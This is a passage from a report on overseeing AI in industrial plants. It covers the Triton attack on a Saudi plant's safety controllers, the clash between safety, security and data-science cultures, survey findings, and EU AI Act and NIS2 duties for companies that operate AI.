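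At the reactor, the new link needs monitoring software and someone to read its alerts. If the CISO is responsible for the risk but the plant controls the budget, the plant manager can refuse to pay for monitoring without being held accountable for an intrusion. If they share the budget, each side can agree that monitoring is necessary and wait for the other to pay. Staff time is also scarce. Only 9% of the people in the SANS survey spent all their working time on control system security, and half also worked on IT security. SANS and the survey's sponsor both had some interest in showing that companies spend too little.

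### The Triton attack

In 2017, intruders reached the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia after crossing the IT network, the buffer network and the control network. The case shows what can happen when a weakness in one department's equipment exposes another's. Idaho National Laboratory identifies the victim as Petro Rabigh in the title of its *Case Study* (2022). E&E News gives the same name in a 2019 reconstruction based partly on anonymous sources and unpublished documents. Julian Gutmanis, who led an early investigation at the plant, declined to name it.

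Gutmanis and Schneider Electric, which made the safety controllers, agree on the main events. In June the plant had a problem with a safety controller and sent equipment to Schneider's laboratory, which found nothing wrong with it. In August the safety system shut down part of the plant. Investigators then found malicious software, later called Triton or Trisis, that intruders had used to try to reprogram the safety controllers. The shutdowns were expensive, but there was no explosion or toxic release.

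#### The June trip and its diagnosis

The June shutdown happened on a Saturday evening, when few engineers were on site. Gutmanis said the inquiry that followed included a mechanical and engineering analysis but no cybersecurity analysis (CyberScoop, *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented*, 2019). The plant treated the event as a malfunction and resumed production. Gutmanis blames the shutdown on the same intruders, who he says ran their programs several more times before August.

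Schneider disputes part of this. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) gives both accounts. Gutmanis said Schneider collected logs and checked the equipment before studying the data in its laboratory. Schneider said it wasn't on site in June, and that the plant removed the main processors itself and shipped them to California. The processors' memory cleared when they lost power, so Schneider could test only whether they still worked. E&E News reports that Schneider's specialists ran tests at the plant, which supports Gutmanis's account.

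Marina Krotofil, who analysed the malware at the security company FireEye, supports Schneider's point about the memory. She told Rhysider, host of the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, that Triton sat in the controller's memory and did nothing until it received a particular message. A laboratory could therefore have tested the processors correctly and found no fault. But in August, Gutmanis's team found evidence outside the controllers. They discovered the intruders' tools on an engineering workstation, which is used to program the controllers, and traced the connections through firewall records. Nobody appears to have made a similar search in June, when staff were asking whether a machine had broken.

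#### The August trip

The safety system shut down part of the plant again at 7:43 p.m. on Friday 4 August, according to E&E News, though Dark Reading gives the date as 7 August. Early public reports mentioned one affected controller, but Gutmanis later said there were six. The controllers protected sensitive equipment, including burners, and he described the worst case as a release of hydrogen sulphide, a potentially lethal gas.

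The intruders probably didn't mean to cause a shutdown. Gutmanis thinks they wanted to alter the safety controllers without anyone noticing, and Krotofil told Rhysider that Triton could have kept the process running through a dangerous condition. Instead, the controllers detected a problem with the intruders' code and, as designed, moved the plant to a safe state.

Staff at the plant still didn't know that they were dealing with an attack. Gutmanis recalled that he was first invited to a phone call about mechanical problems, on which a security analyst would only need to confirm that nothing was wrong. He asked for details, heard about strange logins on a Friday night, and wanted to get on a plane. His team came from outside the plant and had to interview employees to learn how its networks were connected. E&E News reports that the investigators worked for Saudi Aramco, which owned 37.5%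 of Petro Rabigh but wasn't responsible for its security.

#### The boundary and the key switches

Gutmanis said the plant's network was secure on paper, but he found a badly configured buffer network and a compromised remote access system. The intruders came in through the remote access system, crossed the buffer network and took control of the engineering workstation. The plant's firewalls had recorded both successful and failed connections, which let his team reconstruct the route. Antivirus software had also flagged a tool for stealing Windows passwords. The published interviews don't make clear whose job it was to act on these warnings.

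Each safety controller has a physical key switch that an engineer must turn to "program" before the controller will accept new code over the network. E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only the controllers that someone had left in that position. Schneider also says, in Control Global's *Anatomy of a cyber-attack and successful recovery* (2018), that part of the safety system had been left in program mode, but it applies the phrase to the workstation and doesn't mention the June shutdown. Rhysider says plant staff saw a daily alert about the key switches and cleared it each time. This comes from his narration, not from the investigators he interviewed, so it is less certain than the position of the switches.

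The attack needed both weaknesses. The workstation could not have installed the new code if the keys had been turned to "run". Even with a key left in "program", a remote intruder could not have used it without being able to reach the workstation from the office network. Engineers may have thought the keys mattered little because a firewall protected the workstation, while network staff may have assumed that the safety controllers could protect themselves. No published evidence shows that anyone at the plant reasoned this way, but separate teams can easily make this kind of mistake because each knows its own weaknesses and has to trust the other's safeguards.

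Phil Neray, a vice-president at the security company CyberX, told Dark Reading that no one had clearly defined which team had to make sure that security controls were in place and working. This is the most direct claim about responsibility, and it fits what Gutmanis found. But the article doesn't describe Neray as an investigator, and it gives no job description or company document to support his claim. Dark Reading also notes that safety systems usually belong to engineering teams, not security teams. That describes the industry and doesn't establish who looked after the key switches at this plant, so the case can't show which of the four arrangements failed.

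A single team under the CISO might have noticed the poor firewall settings, but it would have needed authority over the safety controllers to have the keys turned back. A team of engineers could have turned the keys back, but might still have treated the June shutdown as an equipment fault because that was the kind of fault they knew how to find. Under any arrangement, the plant could have required both an engineering and a security investigation after an unexplained trip, and named one person who could delay the restart until both were complete.

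Gutmanis told Rhysider that his team became involved a couple of weeks after the August shutdown. By then, managers had already weighed the cost of staying offline and decided to restart the plant. The intruders were still active. After the investigators copied the malicious files from the workstation, someone deleted the originals. Naser Aldossary, who worked with Gutmanis, remembered walking outside during the investigation and wondering whether the air was safe to breathe.

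The manager of the hypothetical reactor would face a similar decision if the safety system tripped at 110 °C after an intruder sent a false rush order over the new link. If the manager asked only the control engineer, whose tests show that the controller works, the reactor could restart with the intruder still connected.

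## How safety cultures differ and what that does to oversight

After such a trip, a control engineer may test only the controller out of professional habit, while a security analyst would look for strange logins and a data scientist would check whether the model had received bad data. A group's safety culture consists of the shared habits and assumptions that determine how it notices, reports and acts on danger. *From organisational culture to communities of practice* (Haavik, Grøtan and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to the International Atomic Energy Agency's investigation of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which identified poor safety culture as the cause.

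An AI system in a plant brings together at least three of these cultures. The table simplifies them.

| | Process safety engineering | IT security | Software and AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | A fire, explosion or toxic release, or the loss of a safeguard against one | Someone reads, changes or blocks a system without permission | The software does worse than the last version, or worse than its users need |
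| What counts as evidence | Equipment failure rates, hazard studies, tests of each safeguard | Known weaknesses, attackers' methods, logs, attempts to break in | Accuracy on test data, comparison with the last version, results in live use |
| Acceptable pace of change | Months or years, often tied to a planned shutdown | Days, if a weakness is serious | Days or weeks, with a quick return to the old version if needed |
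| Reason to stop | A safeguard is missing, or the process has left the limits that engineers studied | Signs of an intruder | Measured performance drops |

The third column reflects common software practice. It has less evidence behind it than the other two columns because none of the field studies described below was designed to study AI developers.

Safety engineers and security staff work from different evidence. *Regulating digitisation of critical infrastructures* (Michalec, Milyaeva and Rashid, 2022) draws on 30 interviews with UK cybersecurity practitioners in 2020 and 2021. It found that safety engineers rely on a long history of equipment failure rates, while security staff have to anticipate what an adversary will do next. A plant may have records of thousands of similar pumps, but *Integrated management of safety and security in Seveso sites* (Ylönen, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2022)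 could draw on only 82 cyber incidents from the chemical industry and similar sectors worldwide over fifty years. Attackers also change their methods when defences improve.

Safety and security staff also treat information differently. According to Ylönen and colleagues, safety management depends on openness and security management on concealment. Their example is nuclear plants, where safety staff want clear labels on critical equipment during maintenance so that nobody touches it by mistake, but the labels would also help a saboteur find it. At the hypothetical reactor, the process safety engineer would want every shift to hear about an input that makes the AI recommend a dangerous temperature, while the CISO's staff might want as few people as possible to know.

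### A recommendation that is right 99 times in 100

Suppose the reactor's AI recommends a setpoint every hour, and the data-science team reports that 99 in 100 recommendations are right. The process safety engineer would first ask how often the wrong ones could lead to an explosion. With invented but plausible figures, the calculation goes like this:

- The AI makes 8,760 recommendations a year, of which about 88 are wrong.
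- One wrong recommendation in ten would overheat the reactor, which makes about nine a year.
- The control-room operator catches nine out of ten of those, so about one a year gets through.
- The emergency cooling fails one time in a hundred, so an explosion happens about once in 110 years.

If the company tolerates one such explosion in 10,000 years, the risk is about 90 times too high. The engineer would also object to the multiplication, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose the cooling jacket is badly fouled for 1% of the year, and the AI is wrong in all of those hours and right in all the others. Its accuracy is still 99%, but it fails when the reactor has the least cooling to spare. After weeks of good advice, the operator is also less likely to catch the mistake.

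The CISO's staff would ask who can change the AI's inputs. An intruder who controls the price feed can search for prices that produce a dangerous recommendation and send them repeatedly. A score measured on ordinary data doesn't estimate how often that would happen.

The data-science team would compare the AI with the alternative. If the last version was right 97 times in 100 and the new one is right 99 times, the new one removes two-thirds of the errors, and each week of delay allows mistakes that the team already knows how to prevent. The argument has merit. If operators working alone choose a bad temperature more often than the AI does, refusing the AI also carries a risk, and the process safety engineer should have to estimate it. But the team needs to count dangerous errors separately, because one error that overheats the reactor is worse than three that waste electricity.

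### A security patch that needs a shutdown

Suppose a vendor finds a weakness in the supervisory computer that sends setpoints to the reactor's controller. An intruder in the buffer network could use it to change the reactor's temperature. The vendor issues a patch, but installing it requires shutting down the reactor for two days, and the next planned shutdown is five months away.

The CISO's staff would want the patch installed this week, since attackers can study it to find the weakness it fixes. The process safety engineer would point out that stopping and restarting a reactor is dangerous, and that the patch could change how the computer handles alarms. Evripidou and Watson report in *Understanding Operational Technology Personnel's Mindsets and Their Effect on Cybersecurity Perceptions* that companies plan such updates months to years ahead. In critical systems, an update may also require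 the company to renew its safety assurance case, the documented argument that the system is safe, and a regulator often has to approve the renewal.

A software developer might suggest installing a patch on one machine, watching it for a day, and reverting if anything goes wrong. That works for a web service with two hundred identical servers, but a plant with only one reactor has no spare on which to test the patch.

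The company could close the network path to the supervisory computer now and install the patch at the planned shutdown. This would resolve most of the security objection without an extra restart. It would also cut off the AI, so the control-room operator would hold the reactor at 80 °C for five months, and the plant would lose the savings that justified buying the AI. The security and safety staff could both accept this plan, but they can't order it unless they have authority over production.

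### Field studies of safety and security staff

Evripidou and Watson interviewed 72 people with OT security roles at 49 companies, mostly in the UK. At least 45 of them had considerable experience in engineering or automation. The researchers didn't interview plant staff directly, so their account of plant culture comes from people whose job is to change it.

Interviewees said that plants encourage staff to report unsafe acts and challenge the people who commit them. At some plants, anyone may stop a job that looks unsafe without repercussions. Interviewees saw no comparable habit for security, partly because an insecure act usually has no immediate physical effect. Sharing a password doesn't look dangerous the way reaching into an open electrical cabinet does. A bad setpoint from an AI system is more like the shared password, because the reactor may run for weeks before the cooling fails.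 The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI had a similar difficulty, because they could see the valves moving oddly but no sign of harm.

Several interviewees also described mutual stereotypes. A senior automation manager recalled that the engineers' cabinets at one plant had neat, labelled cables, while the IT cabinet nearby was too tangled to close. The engineers concluded that IT people were amateurs. Another interviewee said that engineers leave working equipment alone, but IT staff always see something to improve. If AI developers have the same reputation, a control engineer may discount their warning about a model before hearing the reason for it.

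Plant crews can have good reason to leave equipment alone. For *The Shadow Warriors*, Zanutto, Shreeve and colleagues conducted 25 interviews in the UK and Italy over three years, mainly with engineers, security managers and vendors. A security consultant said that plant crews became "crazy with fear" when security staff proposed even simple tests, such as checking which network ports were open. The researchers accept that the crews had reason to be afraid, since a security test can bring down significant parts of a system. But they also describe how staff may silence alarms during maintenance, or replace the same valve several times, without considering the possibility of an attack.

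For some equipment, it is also unclear which of the two groups is responsible. A maintenance engineer at a power company told Zanutto and colleagues that nobody had said who looked after certain equipment connected to its telemetry, which sends readings from remote sites. The engineer said, "sometimes you don't know whether you should be touching it or not." One of Evripidou and Watson's interviewees described a similar gap in written procedures, which cover how to start and shut down a unit but not what operators should do if they suspect an attack.

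Ylönen and colleagues conducted 23 interviews in Finland, Italy and the Netherlands on how companies organise cybersecurity and process safety, including eleven with the chemical industry and sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, and seven with regulators. A separate IT unit usually handled cybersecurity, sometimes from a headquarters abroad. IT experts joined some discussions about process safety, but companies often analysed security threats and process hazards separately.

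A security analysis and a traditional process hazard study, done separately, could both miss the reactor's price-feed error. The security analysis looks for malicious intent, but the energy supplier only changed a unit in the feed. The hazard study starts from equipment faults and operating mistakes inside the plant, where everything was working. This is an inference from how the two methods work, since none of the cited studies examined AI that writes to plant controls.

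Staff and managers can also misjudge their own culture. Skotnes sent a questionnaire to all 137 companies that ran electricity networks in Norway in 2012. *Management commitment and awareness creation* (Skotnes, 2015) reports that most respondents rated their managers' commitment to digital safety and security as high, but qualitative studies contradicted them. Companies with more committed managers had also done more training, although this correlation doesn't show that the commitment led to the training. In *Hackers pose a real threat against Norwegian energy providers* (2015), Skotnes agreed that a reliable supply is important but said that people who think mainly about reliability also need to understand digital security.

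### The SANS 2026 survey of leaders and practitioners

The SANS Institute's 2026 general survey on industrial security shows how differently people can judge the same emergency plans. SANS asked industrial security leaders whether their plants would keep running if an intruder compromised the company's IT, and asked 696 practitioners whether their plants could run by hand. The figures come from Help Net Security.

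| | Security leaders | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| What has failed | The company's IT | Central control of the process |
| How the plant would run | On control systems cut off from IT, or by hand | By hand |
| For how long | Indefinitely or "temporarily" | More than 48 hours |
| Answers | 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% temporarily by hand. Nobody expected reduced operation or a halt. | 15% said their critical processes could do this safely, 34% said partly, and 40% did not know. |

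The figures of 100% for leaders and 15% for practitioners aren't directly comparable because the two groups answered different questions. If an intruder encrypts the office computers at the hypothetical plant, the reactor's control system may keep working, and the operator can still use the screens. The practitioners had to imagine losing the central control system as well. "Temporarily" could also mean twelve hours, so a CISO who expects to manage by hand and an operator who doubts they could last two days might both be right about the same plant. SANS also warned that its leadership sample was smaller than the main one.

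The 40% who did not know are more informative, because their answer cannot be read as confidence, however the question was worded. The leaders' unanimity is also striking. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that 72% of respondents who had an incident said it led to downtime, and that the share reporting an effect on safety rose from 8% to 13% in a year. Those incidents involved industrial systems, so they were a harder test than an IT compromise alone, but intruders who enter through IT sometimes move into industrial systems.

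Few leaders had tested their expectations. Only 14% reported routine technical checks, such as searching control systems for intruders, while 43% described this work as ad hoc or missing major elements. Leaders said IT security had to attend 83% of their industrial tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a simulated emergency, and the OT security team had to attend 71%. Plant managers and front-line engineers and operators, who would have to run the process by hand, had to attend only 58%.

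The same people would have to take over from an AI system. If the AI has set the reactor's temperature for two years, a new operator may never have set it alone. In the survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response to an incident or create severe operational risk. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 33% were deploying AI or automation to make up for possible staff shortages. When an AI replaces a veteran, the plant also loses some of the knowledge it needs to run without the AI.

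Claroty, which sells industrial security products, sponsored the survey, according to its *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026). The company benefits from worrying figures about attacks and detection, but has less obvious reason to care whether operators can run a plant by hand.

### Whether "culture" means incentives and authority

These groups may disagree because their employers pay them for different things. Evripidou and Watson found that uptime can count towards plant staff's performance targets and bonuses, and that customer contracts may allow few interruptions. A plant manager with a production bonus therefore has a reason to postpone a patch, whatever the manager believes about security. One of Zanutto and colleagues' informants mentioned a bonus for security staff based on how many alerts they handled in a year. Such a bonus gives an analyst a reason to close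 an alert from the AI's server quickly, without phoning the process safety engineer.

Haavik and colleagues give a theoretical version of this objection, arguing that culture mainly results from how people work over time rather than determining how they work. Their paper is mostly conceptual, with illustrations from the internal documents of three oil and gas companies and some early interviews. At one company, representatives of the cybersecurity group agreed that IT and OT staff had clearly different cultures, while a security manager saw no difference. Cultural difference is a weak basis for dividing up oversight if colleagues can't agree that it exists.

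None of these studies changed bonuses while keeping training the same, which would be a good way to test whether bonuses affect how staff behave. The Triton attack suggests that both explanations are partly right. After the June shutdown, staff at the Saudi plant had a strong financial reason to find the real cause, because another shutdown would be expensive, yet they looked for a mechanical fault. Professional habit could explain why they looked there, and they may have stopped when they did because staying offline was expensive.

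The right to stop an unsafe job, the best-known example of safety culture, works because managers have granted workers that authority and promised not to punish anyone who uses it. Teaching a data scientist to recognise the signs of a fouled cooling jacket may take years, but a company can decide much sooner who may stop the AI and make sure that person doesn't lose a bonus for doing so.

### Safety at BP before the Texas City explosion

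The comparison so far may also make the plants' safety culture look better than it is. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170 while staff were restarting a unit after maintenance. At the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel examined safety culture and management at all five of BP's US refineries, but did not investigate the cause of the explosion.

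In its January 2007 report, the panel found that BP had emphasised personal safety, such as preventing falls and vehicle accidents, but not process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and toxic releases. BP had mistakenly taken improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. The panel found problems with process safety culture at all five refineries, including tolerance of serious departures from safe operating practice. BP had also given refinery managers wide discretion without clearly defining their responsibilities for process safety. The panel did not think such failings were limited to BP.

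These findings weaken the case for having security or AI staff simply copy the plant's safety culture. Many of the habits that impressed Evripidou and Watson's interviewees, such as holding the handrail, checking tools and opening meetings with a word about safety, mainly prevent personal injuries. A refinery can do all of this and still leave its pressure equipment uninspected. Evripidou and Watson note that a company's support for safety does not always lead to safe actions, especially when safety conflicts with production. Michalec and colleagues also advise caution, because methods built on failure rates don't carry over to attacks by an adversary.

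Both BP's injury rate and the AI's 99% accuracy summarise frequent, mostly minor events, but managers can mistake either for evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. A plant manager who sees accuracy rise from 97% to 99% might relax, even if all the remaining errors occur when the cooling is weak.

But the panel found that BP had sometimes failed to act promptly on deficiencies that its own hazard assessments, audits and inspections had identified. It did not show that process safety engineers lack the right methods. At the reactor, BP's delays are a reason to give the process safety engineer real influence over the AI and not to assume that the plant manager will always argue for safety.

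### Measures for joint working

Companies have tried several ways to bring these groups together, most with little evidence behind them. Ylönen and colleagues found that sites with dangerous substances already shared guarding and emergency exercises, but that joint identification of safety and security risks was uncommon. Joint identification is the measure most likely to catch a problem like the price-feed error, because it puts someone who understands the cooling jacket in a room with someone who understands the data feed. The researchers recommend it but do not report whether sites that use it have fewer incidents.

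Putting safety and security under one executive doesn't seem to be enough to align them. Several of the companies that Haavik and colleagues studied had put both under one executive vice-president for this purpose, but in the early interviews, cooperation still seemed to happen mostly within safety or within security.

Training selected engineers looks more promising. Evripidou and Watson describe considerable and successful efforts to turn control and instrumentation engineers into OT security specialists, but found the effect of general awareness training less clear. Interviewees who had worked in plants said knowing the staff's language and habits made their job easier. However, consultancies and security companies often hire these specialists away, so a plant that depends on one may soon have to train another. The evidence is the judgement of people who do this work, some of whom have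 an interest in its success.

Security staff can also gain trust by dropping a measure that adds little. The CISO of a water company told Evripidou and Watson about deciding against one security control because other means could achieve the same result. Skotnes found that Norwegian network companies used interactive training less than one-way communication, such as written information, which gives staff no way to warn the security department that, for example, a new login rule will lock out the night shift.

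Regular testing is the only measure discussed here for which there are figures. In the SANS survey, 46% of organisations that tested their recovery plans at least once a year and fully included industrial systems in them expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are predictions, not measured recoveries, and well-run companies may simply be more likely both to plan and test this way and to expect a fast recovery. The 46% also comes from a small group, since only 16% of respondents had fully included industrial systems in their plans. SANS recommends running the tests with the operators who would have to control the plant by hand.

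The hypothetical plant could base such an exercise on the price-feed error. The organisers would give the control-room operator, the control engineer, the CISO's staff and the data-science team the readings each would see in a real incident, then announce that the AI was no longer available. Within an hour, the company would know whether anyone had called the process safety engineer.

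## What laws, standards and official guidance require of the operating company

Whether a company must involve its process safety engineer in decisions about an AI system depends largely on its country and industry. The table covers six instruments that could apply. The joint guidance is specifically about AI in OT, but it is voluntary. The binding rules differ in whom they assign duties to, and most of them do not mention AI.

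| Instrument | Whom it names | What they must do | Does it cover AI? | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI in OT, seven countries | Companies that run critical infrastructure, including the CEO and CISO | Follow four principles and set clear roles | Yes | Nothing, because it is advice |
| EU AI Act | The AI's provider and its deployer | For high-risk AI, meet technical requirements (provider) and assign competent people to oversee it (deployer) | Yes | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
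| NIS2, the EU cybersecurity directive | The management body | Approve and oversee security measures, and take training | Not specifically | Fines, and possible liability for the management body |
| NERC CIP, the North American grid security standards | One senior manager, by name | Lead compliance with the standards | Not specifically | In the US, penalties that can exceed $1 million per violation per day |
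| US process safety rule | The employer | Study the hazards and set safe limits | Not specifically | Fines, and possible prosecution if a wilful violation kills a worker |
| IEC 62443-2-1, an international security standard | The operating company | Run a security programme and assign roles | Not specifically | Nothing, unless a contract or law requires compliance |

### The joint guidance of December 2025

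Nine agencies jointly published CISA's guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, on 3 December 2025. They include the FBI, the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada and the UK. BP and five security vendors, including Fortinet and Nozomi Networks, contributed to the guidance.

The agencies organise their advice under four principles:

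- **Understand AI.** The company should learn how AI can fail in a plant, train its staff, and agree with its suppliers on who does what during the system's life.
- **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** It should check whether an established technology would do the job, protect plant data, and ask vendors what AI their products contain.
- **Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks.** It should assign roles, test the AI away from the live plant first, and include it in existing security reviews.
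- **Embed oversight and failsafe practices.** It should monitor the AI, keep people involved in important decisions, and plan for the AI's failure.

Under the second principle, the owner of the hypothetical reactor would have to ask whether a conventional controller could achieve most of the energy savings. The data-science team might not raise that question.

The third principle's governance clause lists who should take part. Senior leadership, including the CEO and CISO, should commit to managing the AI securely. Experts in OT, IT and AI should identify risks, and cybersecurity teams should help write policies that protect plant data. The company should also include AI vendors where it needs them for oversight. CISA and ASD's ACSC want everyone involved, such as data owners, model developers and end users, to have clear roles. One stated reason is to avoid confusion over responsibilities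 after a safety incident.

The clause does not specify which of these people makes the final decision, and its list omits the plant manager and the process safety engineer. A company could reasonably count the process safety engineer as an OT expert, but it could also fill that place with a network specialist who knows nothing about the reaction. At the reactor, a committee built strictly from the list would include the head of cybersecurity but might not include anyone who knows about the deposits in the cooling jacket.

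The agencies' worked example has a similar gap. A fictional company considers AI that would predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The example lists the operations team, maintenance staff and equipment owners as key stakeholders. It also sets safety and security requirements, such as protecting the data and keeping false alarms rare, but lists no safety engineer or security specialist. This omission matters less for a maintenance forecast than for an AI system that sets a reactor's temperature.

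The agencies open the fourth principle by stating that humans are responsible for functional safety, but they leave the company to decide who is responsible, such as the board, the process safety engineer or the control-room operator on shift.

According to its disclaimer, the guidance imposes no requirements and does not override existing legal duties, so a company faces no penalty for ignoring it. A court might treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done, although the agencies did not write it for that purpose. The agencies acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that plants require. A company therefore remains responsible even if it buys a product with an AI certificate.

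### The EU AI Act and the meaning of "safety component"

The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding, but its main duties for industrial AI apply only to "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on whether the AI is a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act's definition of that term in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them.

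The amendment also adds two paragraphs about software that improves performance. AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of tasks such as optimisation or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The reactor's AI shows why both paragraphs matter. Its vendor sells it as a way to cut the cost per tonne. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, defines "intended purpose" to include what the provider writes in sales material. The AI is therefore an optimiser by its intended purpose, but its possible consequences could make it a safety component, because a wrong setpoint can overheat the reactor.

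The company's lawyers could still argue that the price-feed error was not a "failure or malfunctioning", because the software worked as its developers intended and only the input was wrong. They could also argue that the separate emergency cooling protects people whatever the AI does. The legal department therefore needs the process safety engineer to judge whether that cooling would work at 90 °C before it can classify the software.

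However, the classification may have little effect on this reactor. The Act's critical infrastructure category covers only certain sectors, and chemical production is not on the list given by RTR, an Austrian regulator. The listed sectors are critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

AI can also be high-risk under product law. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* describes how AI can qualify as a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, that certain EU laws cover. The product must also require assessment by an outside body. The reactor vessel might meet these conditions, but an optimiser that the company buys separately may not be a component of the vessel.

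If the reactor's AI is not high-risk, the company's main remaining duty under the Act is to support "AI literacy". It must take measures to help staff understand the AI they use, taking account of their training and the setting. Under the amendment, it does not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, so a short course for control-room operators might be enough, even if none could recognise a bad setpoint afterwards.

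### High-risk AI at an electricity utility

An electricity utility works in a sector that the Act lists. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on how to apply the high-risk category. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the guidelines set three conditions: the AI must be a safety component, a company in a listed sector must use it to manage and operate its infrastructure, and the government must have designated that company a "critical entity" under a separate EU law. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a large utility but not at a smaller one that the government has not designated.

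European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, shows where the Commission would draw the line for electricity.

| AI tool | High-risk? | The Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Finds anomalies in grid data for a person to check | No | It only adds to the information behind a decision |
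| Warns the control centre of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several |
| Forecasts imbalances between supply and demand, for example every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to potential harm |
| Watches the grid's communication networks for intruders | No | Its sole purpose is cybersecurity |

The two anomaly detectors could be the same software, since both flag unusual grid data and leave a person to decide what to do. The classification seems to depend on how closely the provider's description ties the tool to critical decisions, which gives providers a reason to play down that connection.

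The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings is also incomplete. It argues that a false warning does not itself cause an outage, but control-room staff may switch loads in response to one, and they may do nothing if the AI misses a real problem. Other safeguards may catch either mistake, which is presumably why the Commission stresses that the tool is only one precaution.

The imbalance forecast is harder to reconcile with the amended Act. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but would not class the system as high-risk. A utility could reasonably ask whether that disruption would "endanger health and safety", for example by cutting power to people who depend on medical equipment. The Commission's examples don't settle the question because, according to its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general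 principles* (2026), the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

The exclusion for cybersecurity is narrower than it first appears. The tool in the Commission's example watches network traffic and alerts security staff, and it works independently of the equipment that controls the grid. If the utility later let the tool disconnect any controller it suspected an intruder had taken over, a false alarm could leave a substation without remote control. The tool's purpose would still be security, but it would no longer match the Commission's example.

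### Providers, deployers and human oversight

The Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses the system under its own authority. The vendor is usually the provider, and the operating company is usually the deployer. The Act uses "operator" to mean any of these parties, as well as importers and distributors, but not the person in the control room.

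The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. For AI in critical infrastructure, the provider checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, and the 2026 amendment left it unchanged. The company must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must also make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the AI's purpose. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may create a risk to health or safety, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

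The requirement for authority matters because people who can stop an AI system may not be sure they are allowed to, as the operators' phone calls at Yokkaichi suggest. Article 26 does not specify which post should have that authority, so a utility could assign oversight to a shift supervisor, a grid engineer or a member of the data-science team, provided that person met all four conditions.

The duty on input data would only partly prevent a mistake like the price-feed error, because a utility controls its own sensors but not the units in which an outside supplier sends prices. The utility does control whether its software checks the units before using the prices, so a regulator might still find that it had failed in its duty.

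A deployer can also become a provider, often through a decision that looks purely technical. Under Article 25, this happens if the company:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose a utility buys demand-forecasting software and its data-science team connects the forecast to a program that cuts power to districts when the grid is overloaded. If helping to control these cutoffs makes the software a safety component, the utility has taken on the provider's duties, perhaps without its lawyers knowing. The original vendor would normally have to share technical documents and known weaknesses, but the amendment exempts a vendor that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

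A company that builds its own AI has no vendor to share these duties with. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a utility whose data-science team develops a high-risk system is probably both provider and deployer. The law treats the utility much like a manufacturer, even though its managers may think of the project as internal software.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

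According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to start the following month for critical infrastructure:

| What applies | From |
|---|---|
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025, with a lighter duty since 27 July 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
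| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk AI intended for public authorities, including older systems | 2 August 2030 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on technical standards being ready. It advises companies not to plan on another extension.

Many systems may be exempt from the duties for much longer. A high-risk system that is already on the market or in service before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. According to the amendment's recitals, which explain its provisions, this exemption covers all units of the same type and model. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit of a grid-monitoring system in November 2027, another utility can install an identical unit in 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties, including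 the duty to assign competent people to oversee it.

A privately owned utility could therefore run the same AI for a decade without that legal duty. It is unclear whether retraining the model on new grid data counts as a significant design change. A vendor that wanted to keep the exemption would have a reason to avoid larger changes, even ones that would make the system safer.

### NIS2 and the management body

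Article 20 of NIS2, a directive the EU adopted in 2022, requires a company's management body, usually the board, to approve the company's cybersecurity measures and oversee their implementation. Its members must also take training. National law must make it possible to hold the management body liable if the company fails to put proper measures in place. Each EU country applies the directive through its own legislation, so details such as personal liability can differ.

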